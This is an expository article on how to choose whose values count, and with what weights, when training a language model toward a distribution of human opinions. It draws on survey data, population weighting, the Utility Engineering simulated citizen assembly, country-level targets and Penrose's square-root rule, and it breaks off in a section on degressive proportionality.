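# Choosing whose values count, and for how much, when an AI model is trained toward a distribution of human values

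## What a distributional target is and what must be chosen to build one

A distributional value target specifies, for each question, the share of a population that holds each answer, and an AI model is trained to reproduce those shares. If 60 percent of a population supports a policy and 40 percent opposes it, a model that meets the target gives the supporting answer about 60 percent of the time. Most training instead uses a point target, which specifies one answer, or one ranking of outcomes, for each question.

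The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Researchers have tried it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and then drawing one. It therefore has a distribution over the answers to any multiple-choice question, and further training can move that distribution closer to that of a group of people. Before that training starts, somebody has to decide which group to use and how much each member's answer counts.

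### Why keep the disagreement

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans how high a priority the federal government should give to spending more on education for the sake of future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces the answers: 53.8 percent called it a top priority, 34.0 percent important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent a lower priority, and 3.9 percent said the government should not do it. A distributional target keeps all four percentages, while a point target built from the most common answer keeps only "a top priority".

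Total variation distance gives a measure of what the point target loses. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a list of answers it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

If a model always answers "a top priority", its distance from the Pew distribution is 0.46, the share of respondents whose answer the model never gives.

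The usual method of alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. In *Position*, which set out a research program for pluralism in AI, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that this method fits the model to an average preference and so treats human variation as noise when it is signal. Their point is strongest where people disagree because they want different things. Averaging helps correct the error when three of ten raters misread a question, but there is no error to correct when three care more about liberty and seven care more about equality.

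Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. Later work has mostly followed this definition. Sorensen and colleagues also found some evidence that ordinary alignment training moves models away from this goal. They compared several models' answers to international survey questions, before and after alignment, with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. For Google's Gemma 7B, the gap to US respondents (measured as Jensen-Shannon distance) grew from 0.36 to 0.52. The other models moved the same way on these questions, some only slightly. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) later reported a similar pattern. In all ten comparisons, Gemma and Qwen models trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated than the versions without that training.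 Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the size of the effect today is uncertain, but its direction has been fairly consistent.

Matching a distribution has drawbacks too, and Sorensen and colleagues named several. A model that reproduces opinions in proportion to how common they are will also reproduce harmful ones, unless its developer first restricts the answers to a range that people consider reasonable. Randomness is a defect in settings such as customer support, where a company needs the same behavior every time. For many open-ended requests, nobody has collected data on how often people give each response.

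A model that matches its target and gives each user one answer works like random dictatorship, a voting rule that draws one person at random and adopts that person's first choice. Each option therefore wins with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Groups and weights

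Sorensen and colleagues also asked who the target population is for a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, but left the question open. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, argue that researchers often confuse this question with that of what a model should do when people disagree. The model might present the range of views that people defend (Overton pluralism), take on whatever perspective it is given (steerable pluralism), or match how often people give each answer (distributional pluralism). Choosing one of these does not settle whose judgments define success. They could be those of an undivided population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band. Two teams can therefore both achieve distributional pluralism with models that answer differently. In the literature that Wu and Bodhwani could classify, distributional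 work used countries or regions as its reference ten times, subgroups five times and an undivided population three times.

The set of people whose answers define the target is the reference population. Once a designer has divided it into groups, the target takes the form of a weighted average:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \sum_{g} w_g \, P_g(y \mid x), \qquad w_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

Here $x$ is a question and $y$ is one possible answer. $P_g(y \mid x)$ is the share of group $g$ that gives answer $y$. The weight $w_g$ sets how much group $g$ contributes, and the weights sum to one. $P^*(y \mid x)$ is the share of answer $y$ in the target, which the model should reproduce. A group can be as large as a country or as small as one person. For a group of one, $P_g$ puts all its probability on that person's answer. The groups must not overlap, or the formula counts some people twice.

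Writing this formula requires several decisions. One is who has standing, meaning whose views count at all. The sum includes only people with standing, so adjusting the weights among the included groups cannot bring anyone else in. A vote cannot easily settle who has standing, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

The shares $P_g$ are survey estimates, and surveys reach some people more easily than others. Pollsters correct for this with post-stratification, which reweights a sample so that each group counts in proportion to its size in the population. If people over 50 make up 60 percent of a sample but 45 percent of the country, each of their answers gets a weight of 0.75, and each younger person's answer gets a weight of 1.375. The correction is a technical matter once the population is fixed, but it doesn't determine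 whether that population should be, for example, all adults in the United States or all adults in the world.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that equal weights depend on how the designer draws the groups, so they are not a neutral default. If 90 percent of one group and 30 percent of another support a proposal, equal weights put support in the target at 60 percent. If the designer splits the supportive group into two halves with the same opinions and weights the three resulting groups equally, support rises to 70 percent. Weighting each group by its number of members avoids this, because the two halves together then carry the same weight as the original group. But it also lets a large group dominate a small one, which some people who favor equal group weights want to prevent.

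A model can also match the distribution for a whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example in which two groups of equal weight choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model attributes 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to the second. The actual and predicted probabilities for the population are both 0.5, so the total variation distance is zero for the population but 0.6 for each group. This error doesn't matter if the model only answers for the whole population, but a model that tells users what a particular group thinks gets both groups badly wrong.

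Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish estimating what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A pollster who weights groups by their size is trying to describe a population, while a designer who gives a minority extra weight is deliberately changing that description, perhaps for good reasons. Population weights are purely descriptive for a pollster, but using them to train a model that will act on the result is also a choice, because it assumes that groups should count in proportion to their size.

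### A worked case: the simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, carried out the whole procedure, from choosing a population to training a model. They found that language models hold fairly consistent preferences over states of the world, some of them troubling, such as valuing lives in different countries unequally. They proposed to overwrite such preferences with those of a citizen assembly, a group of ordinary people, selected by lot, who study a public question together. They simulated the assembly as follows.

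They began with 373 possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to the United States adopting a national carbon tax, and formed 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is preferable. For each question they drew six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They then assigned each profile a political party, Democrat or Republican with equal probability. They gave a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each profile in turn, instructed it to answer as that person, and counted its answer as a vote. The share of the six votes going to the first outcome became the target $p$ for that question. The procedure includes no exchange of arguments before the vote, so it resembles an opinion poll more than an assembly.

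The team then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of the questions, with this loss (the quantity that training reduces):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-p \log P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2 \mid q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two outcomes, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $P_\theta(o_1 \mid q)$ is the probability that the model chooses the first outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the questions. To preserve the model's general abilities, the team added a second term that kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been before.

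This is a cross-entropy loss with soft labels, meaning that the label $p$ can be a fraction. Suppose four of the six simulated citizens choose the first outcome, so that $p$ is about 0.67. If the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.95, the loss is 1.03. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.67 it reaches its minimum of 0.64. In general, setting the derivative to zero gives $P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) = p$, so training moves the model's probability toward the vote share. A hard label replaces $p$ with 1 whenever the first outcome has a majority. The minimum then lies at a probability of 1, so the model is trained toward a point target.

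Agreement with the assembly on the 2,550 questions held back for testing rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, which shows that the training worked and carried over to comparisons the model had not seen. The increase is weak evidence that the model learned the distribution, because Mazeika and colleagues scored each answer against the assembly's majority vote, which reduces the distribution to a single answer. If the votes split four to two, a model that gives the majority outcome a probability of 0.99 counts as correct even though its total variation distance from the votes is 0.32, while a model that gives it 0.49 counts as wrong even though its distance is only 0.18. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) object to such scores in general because checking only the top answer discards the distributional information. The model probably did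 move toward the vote shares, because it was trained on soft labels, but the accuracy figure cannot confirm it.

Mazeika and colleagues did argue for using a citizen assembly, which they expected to reduce bias and polarization. They offered the following choices without an argument:

- **The country.** Every profile came from the United States, although people all over the world use language models.
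- **The party split.** An even draw leaves out independents and people with no party. It also ignores the rest of the profile, so a simulated resident of Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as a simulated resident of Vermont.
- **The instructions about party.** The prompt told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views, and told simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. That pulls one party toward the center and pushes the other away from it.
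- **Simulated people.** The votes are a language model's guesses about how such people would vote. The team also reported that the trained model's political bias had visibly fallen, but they judged this by comparison with politicians whose views they had simulated with the same Llama model.
- **Six voters.** With so few, the vote share for a single question can take only seven values. About one question in 32, or roughly 400 in all, would have had six voters of the same party.

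The small number of voters probably harmed training less than it first appears. The loss is linear in $p$, so random errors in the vote shares tend to cancel across questions, and each outcome appeared in about 68 of them. The errors don't cancel this way in the scoring. If a population divides 60 to 40 on a question, six randomly drawn members will show a majority for the less popular side about 18 percent of the time and a tie about 28 percent of the time, so even a model that had learned the population's opinions perfectly would lose points.

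Adding simulated voters would shrink these random errors but would not remove the effects of the country, the party draw or the wording of the prompt, which shift the target in a consistent direction.

### Real respondents instead of simulated ones

Other researchers have since changed parts of this method, and some were already working on alternatives when Mazeika and colleagues published. The largest difference is the source of the answers. Suh and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the same month, trained on 3,229 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, using the real distribution of answers for each of many subgroups. Their loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy above only by an amount that does not depend on the model, so the same model minimizes both. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey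 Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same kind of loss to match the answers of whole countries.

These teams also measured success differently. Suh and colleagues used Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn one distribution into the other. On survey questions held out of training, their best model averaged 0.094, compared with 0.138 for the best result from prompting alone and 0.178 for spreading probability evenly over all the answers. Two samples of real people from the same group differed by 0.031, which is about as close as any model could be expected to come. Training on real distributions therefore closes a good part of the gap, though a fair amount remains. Jo, working with a much smaller model, cut the distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13, and noted that few papers train a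 model toward a distribution of human values at all.

Tests of simulated respondents have strengthened the case for using real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of training on individual users' preferences, found that simulated users recovered the broad order of people's preferences but were less consistent at the individual level than real people are with themselves. This matters less for a target that needs only group totals than for one that tracks individuals. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated debates with a real deliberative poll, in which citizens answer questions after discussing them. It concluded that looking like a deliberation and matching the population's views are distinct properties, so a lifelike simulated assembly may still give the wrong share of people holding each view.

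Simulation still has the practical advantage that a simulated voter can answer any question at little cost. Nobody has polled the public on most of the 12,746 comparisons that Mazeika and colleagues used. A developer who uses only real answers has to use fewer questions or rely on the model to generalize from the ones pollsters have asked.

Better data does not settle who should be in the sample. Suh and colleagues used the American public as Pew samples it, as did Jo, while Cao and colleagues used one country at a time. Those choices are reasonable for predicting survey results, which was the main purpose of the Suh and Cao papers, but they need further justification once the target shapes the values of a widely used model.

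Some people think every living person should count equally, wherever they live. Others would set weights by country, either because a model should reflect the country it serves or because each country should have an equal say. There is a case for giving experts more weight on questions where knowledge matters, and for counting future people, who will live with the results but cannot answer a survey. Some critics doubt that any choice of weights solves the problem of one party picking a single set of values for everyone, since whoever sets the weights may hold much the same power.

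## The case for counting every living person equally

If every living person counts equally, each person is a group of one in the target formula. About 8 billion people are alive, so each gets a weight of about one in 8 billion, and an answer's share of the target equals the share of living people who hold it. Little existing research uses such a reference population. Wu and Bodhwani note that even when researchers match an undivided population, it need not be the world's and may be a sample from a single country.

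### From moral equality to equal weights

The argument begins with the idea that nobody's views matter less because of where they were born. That alone doesn't settle the weights, because it also matters who a decision affects. A town can set its parking rules without asking the rest of the world, because the rules don't affect the rest of the world. But when the developer of a widely used AI model decides on its values, that one decision affects users in many countries, along with people who never use the model but live among those who do. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warned in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that a model which over-represents some people's opinions could promote a dominant worldview and make beliefs more alike.

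Anyone who wants unequal weights has to say why one person's values should count for more than another's. A model's developer may be American, most of its training text may be in English, and most of its paying customers may live in rich countries. These facts help explain why a model's opinions lean the way they do, but they don't justify giving a Canadian's view of religion or punishment more weight than a Nigerian's.

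Equal weights for persons also avoid the group-splitting problem described earlier, because nobody can split a person.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) also argues for including the whole world population, but it starts from the belief that humanity should be able to choose its own future. It defines a system's alignment target as the distribution of futures that the system aims to create. If one target governs all powerful systems, or a single all-powerful one, then whoever picks that target is in effect picking humanity's future, so humanity has to pick it. The paper concludes that the target should be the "will of humanity", meaning every human's considered preferences over all possible futures, the preferences that determine what people voluntarily do. It argues that any other target risks suppressing people's ability to pursue the future they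 want.

This argument shows who should choose, but not how much each person's choice should count. Konya and colleagues represent the will of humanity as a table with one row per person and deliberately take no position on how to combine the rows into a decision. Justifying equal weights also requires the premise that people are morally equal.

People could decide, with one vote each, that a powerful AI system should protect certain rights however opinion is distributed, and humanity would still have chosen its own future. The argument therefore supports giving everyone an equal say in choosing the training target more directly than it supports a target that weights everyone's opinions equally.

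### A single powerful system and an ordinary chatbot

Konya and colleagues think the full will of humanity may suit systems that affect all humans, such as the United Nations or perhaps an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). For a system that affects only some people, such as a local government, they think the will of those people is likely the better target.

The case for including everyone in the world in the reference population is strongest for a single system that could shape everyone's future, because nobody could opt out of its effects or switch to a rival. If its designer left out a country, other people would be deciding that country's future.

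An ordinary chatbot has weaker effects, people can choose among several, and its developer can have it answer differently in different countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* that when a survey asked people to choose between freedom and security, 70 percent of Americans chose freedom and 90 percent of Jordanians chose security. A target that weighted the two countries equally would put 40 percent on freedom, a total variation distance of 0.3 from each country's opinions. A single system that sets one policy for both countries has to make some compromise of this kind, but a chatbot can match American opinion for Americans and Jordanian opinion for Jordanians.

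The remaining claim, about chatbots, is more modest. World opinion is a fair default for them because a developer still needs some default for users it knows nothing about, and because a model that talks with people everywhere may gradually shift opinion everywhere, which is the effect that worried Durmus and colleagues. Chat is also harder to separate from tasks with wide effects if a developer uses the same model for both.

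### What the surveys cover

Nobody has surveyed all 8 billion people about their values, so a target that counts everyone equally has to come from samples. One of the most widely used sources is the World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981 and runs a new wave about every five years. Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022 and has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive. Early releases had no data from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. A final update in April 2024 added interviews held there in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

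The survey teams interviewed residents from age 18, or from 16 or 17 where people can vote at that age, whatever their citizenship. They sampled private households, which leaves out people living in prisons, care homes and barracks. The rules required an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and the United States.

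Durmus and colleagues turned part of this material into GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset for testing language models. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. A country's share for an answer is the fraction of its respondents to that question who chose that answer.

Both sources consist of fixed questions with fixed answers, on subjects such as religion, trust and democracy, so a developer has to rely on the training carrying over to everything else people ask a chatbot. In Jo's tests, training on American survey data carried over to other subjects only to the extent that they were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. A model that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

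### From country samples to equal persons

China has about 75 times as many people as Chile, but its wave 7 sample is only three times as large. Pooling such samples unweighted gives each person in a small country far more weight than each person in a large one. Survey researchers correct for this with a population size weight, which is post-stratification with countries as the groups. Zieliński (2015), in *Weighting data in cross-national perspective*, calculates the weight by dividing a country's population by the number of people in its sample, which gives the number of people each respondent represents.

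In the World Values Survey's file for China (2023), each of 3,036 respondents stands for about 458,827 people. Each of 1,200 respondents in the Egypt file stands for about 82,017, and each of 1,000 in the Chile file stands for 18,730. If a designer pools the three samples without weighting them by population, a Chilean counts more than 24 times as much as a Chinese person. Chileans make up 19 percent of the pooled sample but only about 1 percent of the three countries' people. GlobalOpinionQA also needs population weights, because it reports shares by country and a simple average of them would count countries equally instead of people.

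The weights also involve a choice about children. Multiplying the weights by the sample sizes gives 1.393 billion people for China and 98.4 million for Egypt, which are the countries' total populations, including children. Children therefore add to their country's weight, although adults give all the answers. Counting only adults would shrink the share of countries with young populations, such as Nigeria. Someone who takes "every living person" literally will probably prefer to let adults answer for children, since counting only adults gives children no weight.

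The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size, even in a country of 1.4 billion people. With simple random sampling, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be about 2 percentage points for China's sample of 3,036 and 3 for Chile's. Errors from missing groups and dishonest answers probably matter more.

### How closely models match opinion around the world

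A developer who never chooses a reference population still gets a model that fits some populations better than others. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to opinions in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Newer models fit better on average, but they still fit many of the same countries best.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to state what percentage of people would give each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions. They scored the results against opinion in 66 countries, with 1 as a perfect match. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile but only 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar, and it wasn't especially close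 to China either. Liu and colleagues also scored the average human distribution against each country, and it matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did. This is some evidence that a global target would serve most countries better than leaving a model's opinions to chance, although the result could differ for an average that weights every person equally.

Naming the country in the prompt does not remove the imbalance. Jian and colleagues gave nine open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, demographic profiles that included a country, and compared the models' answers to 160 survey questions with those of real people in 59 countries. Mean accuracy (one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence) ranged from 0.538 to 0.739 across the models. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes and more internet use. More than 95 percent of Iraqis say they trust their family completely,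 compared with about 60 percent of Americans, but the most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, predicted around 40 percent for both. On more than half of the questions, the answers it gave for Iraqis were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis.

More recent models have similar trouble. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions in 13 combinations of language and country. GPT-5.4's own answers in English were on average 0.343 away from local opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked how someone from the country would answer, the distance fell to 0.270. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell by only 0.019. These improvements are more informative than the distances themselves, because each model gave a single answer per question and prompt,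 so the distance could not reach zero wherever people disagreed. All four models improved most on religion and had more difficulty with trust in institutions.

Training can correct such errors, but training on only a few groups may just shift them to others. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three small models from the United States, Poland and China with the survey answers of 63 demographic groups. None of the models fit its home country best, and the Chinese one fit Chinese opinion worst. The researchers then trained the Polish model on the five groups it had fit worst. Its error fell by 16.8 percent and its fit improved for all five groups, but the groups it fit worst were now older Chinese people instead of older Americans. A person-equal target would include all of these groups. None of these teams trained a model toward such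 a target, so how well it would work is unknown.

### Gaps, pressure and translation

Wave 7 of the World Values Survey covers only four countries in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. It has no data from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people, or from Saudi Arabia or North Korea. Whatever its designer intends, a target built from wave 7 alone gives people in those three countries a weight of zero.

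Supporters of counting the whole world population can reply that people without data still have standing, so a designer should estimate their opinions instead of dropping them. Surveys have also filled some of the gaps. The University of Michigan's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey*, a funding proposal, says the survey has covered 90 countries over all its waves, with more than 90 percent of the world's population. South Africa is missing from wave 7 but has since had a survey with roughly three times the usual sample, apparently for wave 8, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *TRACKING THE PULSE OF THE PEOPLE*. But using older waves assumes that opinions have not changed much since.

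Language models could supply rough estimates for the remaining countries. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used Gallup World Poll data from 125 countries to test how well four models predict people's beliefs about others' willingness to contribute money to climate action. The predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, similar to ordinary statistical models, and were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries. If surveys also miss those countries, the estimates will be least accurate for the countries where a designer most needs them.

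Political pressure is harder to correct for. Most wave 7 interviews took place face to face, and in an authoritarian state some people will give a stranger the safe answer. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents reported. The model may have misjudged Chinese opinion, or the respondents may have been guarded, and we can't tell which from the survey. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so if pressure shifted Chinese answers to a question by 20 percentage points, the world share would shift by more than 3.

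In authoritarian countries, pressure on respondents probably distorts answers about the government much more than answers about the importance of family. Researchers can hide individual answers, for example by asking how many statements on a list a person agrees with, but not which ones. Excluding these countries would silence people who already have little say at home. A better response is to treat their recorded answers on political questions as uncertain, or to leave the most sensitive questions out of the training target.

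Translation raises a different doubt, because a word such as "democracy" may not mean quite the same thing in every language. The World Values Survey requires a translation into every language that at least 15 percent of a country's population speaks, and validates each one in several stages. Smaller languages can still be left out. Liu and colleagues list six questionnaire languages for India, and Tamil is not one of them. These problems affect any target that combines countries, so they are as much an objection to weighting countries equally as to weighting people equally.

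Language also matters once the model is in use. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to answer the question about freedom and security as a Jordanian. It put all of its probability on freedom when asked in English, but 79 percent on security when asked in Arabic. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of 11 models, found that the position a model treats as politically neutral also shifts with the language of the prompt. A model that matches world opinion in English may therefore fail to match it in Arabic, so its developer would have to train and test it in many languages.

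### Whether the most populous countries would dominate

India and China together have about a third of the world's people, so with equal weights their residents would supply about a third of the target distribution. That share is objectionable only if countries have claims of their own, apart from the claims of the people in them. If only people have claims, an Indian has the same weight as an Icelander, and India's total is large because many people live there.

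People in India and China don't all agree with one another, and they can't crowd out anyone else's views. If 2 percent of humanity holds a view, that view gets 2 percent of the target distribution even if nobody in either country shares it.

Small nations would still have little influence on the target. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so a conviction held by every Icelander and nobody else would make up 0.005 percent of the target, and the model would express it about once in 20,000 answers. People who think a nation's shared way of life deserves weight of its own will see that as a serious defect, and no target that gives each person an equal share can fix it.

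## The case for national populations and for counting by country

A developer can keep Icelanders' values from counting for almost nothing in two ways. It can give the model that Icelanders use its own target, built from Icelanders' answers, or it can keep one target for the whole world and raise Iceland's weight in it. Both approaches treat countries as more than collections of individuals, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different arguments.

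### A separate target for each country

The case for separate targets starts with self-determination, the principle that a people should settle its own affairs. If most residents of a small country disagree with the rest of the world about religion in schools, a chatbot trained on a world target usually gives them the answer they reject, on a matter that affects almost nobody abroad. With separate targets, as with the Americans and Jordanians earlier, neither side has to compromise. Nobody has to decide how much a Dane's answer counts relative to an Indian's, because the two are never averaged together.

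Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that alignment training gives a developer the power to decide which of the views in a model's training text it will repeat and which it will suppress. Because few companies can afford to train powerful models, a handful of them make that decision for users everywhere, and the views they favor come to seem normal. Peter and Devlin think that adding more kinds of people to a developer's dataset helps only a little, because the developer still decides how to use the data. They want local institutions and communities to control alignment.

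Peter and Devlin work through two imagined cases. The first is a chatbot that informs voters before an election. They would have democratic institutions or trusted third parties in the country holding the election oversee it, and have political parties and citizens help design it. They would not let each party run its own version, since that could leave voters in echo chambers. The second is a model that generates dialogue for the minor characters in a video game. Each community would train a small add-on that portrays its own members, license it to game studios, and withdraw the license if the community disliked a storyline. Communities would not need to agree with one another, and a subgroup could split off and train its own version.

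Neither case uses a national distributional target. Peter and Devlin call distributional pluralism unsuitable for both, because the voting chatbot should always present a range of views and a game character should express only one. Their argument therefore supports local control over the target, and a country with that control might or might not choose to match its own distribution of opinion.

Law also matters to a national target, but indirectly. It often records a compromise that a country has already reached, and advice to people who live under that compromise should take it into account. A model doesn't need a national value target to state local law correctly. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs the rule that applies where the tenant lives, and the model shouldn't give the wrong notice period 30 percent of the time because 30 percent of residents would prefer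 a shorter one.

The argument from local knowledge is stronger. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of a content moderator who asks a model whether a post that mocks a religion should stay up. Residents are more likely than outsiders to know whether such a post is a stale joke or a threat to people who were attacked last year. The same paper warns that the countries furthest from a model's default preferences generally have the least data, computing power and access to developers to correct the model. If each country had to arrange its own target, these countries might be the last to get one, even though they need it most.

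### How far models adapt to countries now

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared the answers of Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 with average answers in 90 countries on 55 questions from the World Values Survey. The questions were chosen from those on which countries differ most. Claude's answers correlated most closely with Germany's (0.86). The United States came 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28). On most of the questions, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the national averages.

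Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. In one request, a parent said that their son had just come out as gay and that the grandparents wanted him told this was wrong. Claude's tone changed somewhat, but its position did not measurably change for any country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* reports that other models also barely shifted when given a paragraph describing a country's values.

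Some people will see this as one culture exporting its values, while others will be glad that a gay teenager's father gets the same advice in Egypt as in Sweden. Peter and Devlin themselves worry that people could justify oppression in the name of culture by appealing to a naive relativism that treats every moral belief as valid in its own setting. A supporter of national targets needs some limit that applies in every country, and somebody outside a given country will probably have to set it.

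OpenAI has set such limits for its own local versions. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the company's pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI wants local versions to respect local laws and reflect cultural norms, but says that localization in ChatGPT may change language or tone and not "the substance or balance of facts presented". This allows much less local variation than a separate value target for Estonia would.

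### Extra weight for small countries in one target

Separate targets don't help when one system makes a decision that affects every country. Supporters of country weights want small societies to have a real say in such a decision. Some compare country weights to the United Nations General Assembly, where each member state has one vote. They argue that a society's language, institutions and customs belong to its members jointly, so the society has a claim beyond those of its individual members. A world target dominated by a few very populous countries could also lose ideas that only a small society has tried.

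Suppose three countries have 1,400 million, 330 million and 10 million people, and 20, 60 and 90 percent of their residents, respectively, answer yes to some question. The table shows the target under four weighting rules. The last column shows how much one resident of the smallest country counts relative to one resident of the largest.

| Rule | Weights of the three countries | Yes in the target | Smallest against largest, per person |
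|---|---|---|---|
| Equal persons | 80.5%, 19.0%, 0.6% | 28.0% | 1 |
| 15% shared equally, 85% by population | 73.4%, 21.1%, 5.5% | 32.3% | 10.5 |
| Square root of population | 63.7%, 30.9%, 5.4% | 36.1% | 11.8 |
| Equal countries | 33.3% each | 56.7% | 140 |

If every person counts equally, the smallest country has almost no effect on the target. If all its residents switched to no, the target would fall from 28.0 to 27.5 percent. If every country counts equally, the same switch would lower the target from 56.7 to 26.7 percent, so 10 million people could reverse the majority in a world of 1.74 billion.

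Giving countries equal weight also moves the target away from most people. Averaged over people, the total variation distance between the target and opinion in a person's country is 0.13 when people have equal weight and 0.30 when countries do. The second figure is higher mainly because the target becomes 57 percent yes, while only 20 percent of the 1.4 billion people in the largest country say yes.

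The group-splitting problem described earlier applies to countries too. Under equal country weights, the Soviet Union's breakup into fifteen countries in 1991 would have raised its residents' combined weight almost fifteenfold. Square-root weights reduce this effect, but a country that splits into two equal halves still raises its combined weight by about 41 percent relative to other countries.

Even equal country weights do little for the smallest societies. With about 195 countries in the target, a conviction held by every Icelander and nobody else would appear in about one answer in 195. That is far more often than the one in 20,000 it would get under weighting by population, but an Icelander talking to the model would still rarely hear it. A model trained toward a separate Icelandic target would express it every time. If the aim is for a small nation to have a model that reflects its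 way of life, giving it its own target works much better than changing its weight in a world target.

### Why Penrose's square-root rule does not carry over

Square-root weights may look more principled than other compromises because of an argument that the British scientist Lionel Penrose published in 1946. He wanted people in different countries to have equal influence over an international assembly in which each country votes as a bloc.

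Suppose a country of $N$ voters chooses its position by majority, and each person votes yes or no as if by tossing a coin. One person's vote decides the country's position only if the others split evenly, and the probability of that is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

The chance that one voter is decisive in a country's vote is about 1 in 4,000 with 10 million voters and about 1 in 47,000 with 1,400 million. The larger country has 140 times as many voters, but each of them is only about 12 times less likely to be decisive. A person's influence on the assembly is this probability multiplied by the country's voting power there. For everyone to have the same influence, a country's voting power has to grow with the square root of its population.

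Because a distributional target involves no national majority vote, one person in country $g$ who changes an answer from no to yes raises the target share of yes by $w_g/N_g$, however everyone else in the country answered. This amount is the same for everyone only if $w_g$ is proportional to $N_g$. Penrose's goal of equal influence therefore means weighting each person equally. With square-root weights, each resident of the smallest country in the example would move the target 11.8 times as far as a resident of the largest.

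Penrose's reasoning would apply again if a designer reduced each country to its majority answer and gave that answer the country's whole weight. But that would discard the disagreement within each country, which is what a distributional target is meant to keep.

Square-root weights could still serve as a compromise between counting persons and counting countries, but the exponent would then be a matter of taste. Nothing in Penrose's argument favors 0.5 over 0.75 for a target of this kind, and weights proportional to population to the power 0.75 would put the yes share at 31.2 percent.

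### Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament

The European Union uses a looser compromise called degressive proportionality, which gives more populous countries more weight in total but less per person. Square-root weights meet this definition, as do many others.

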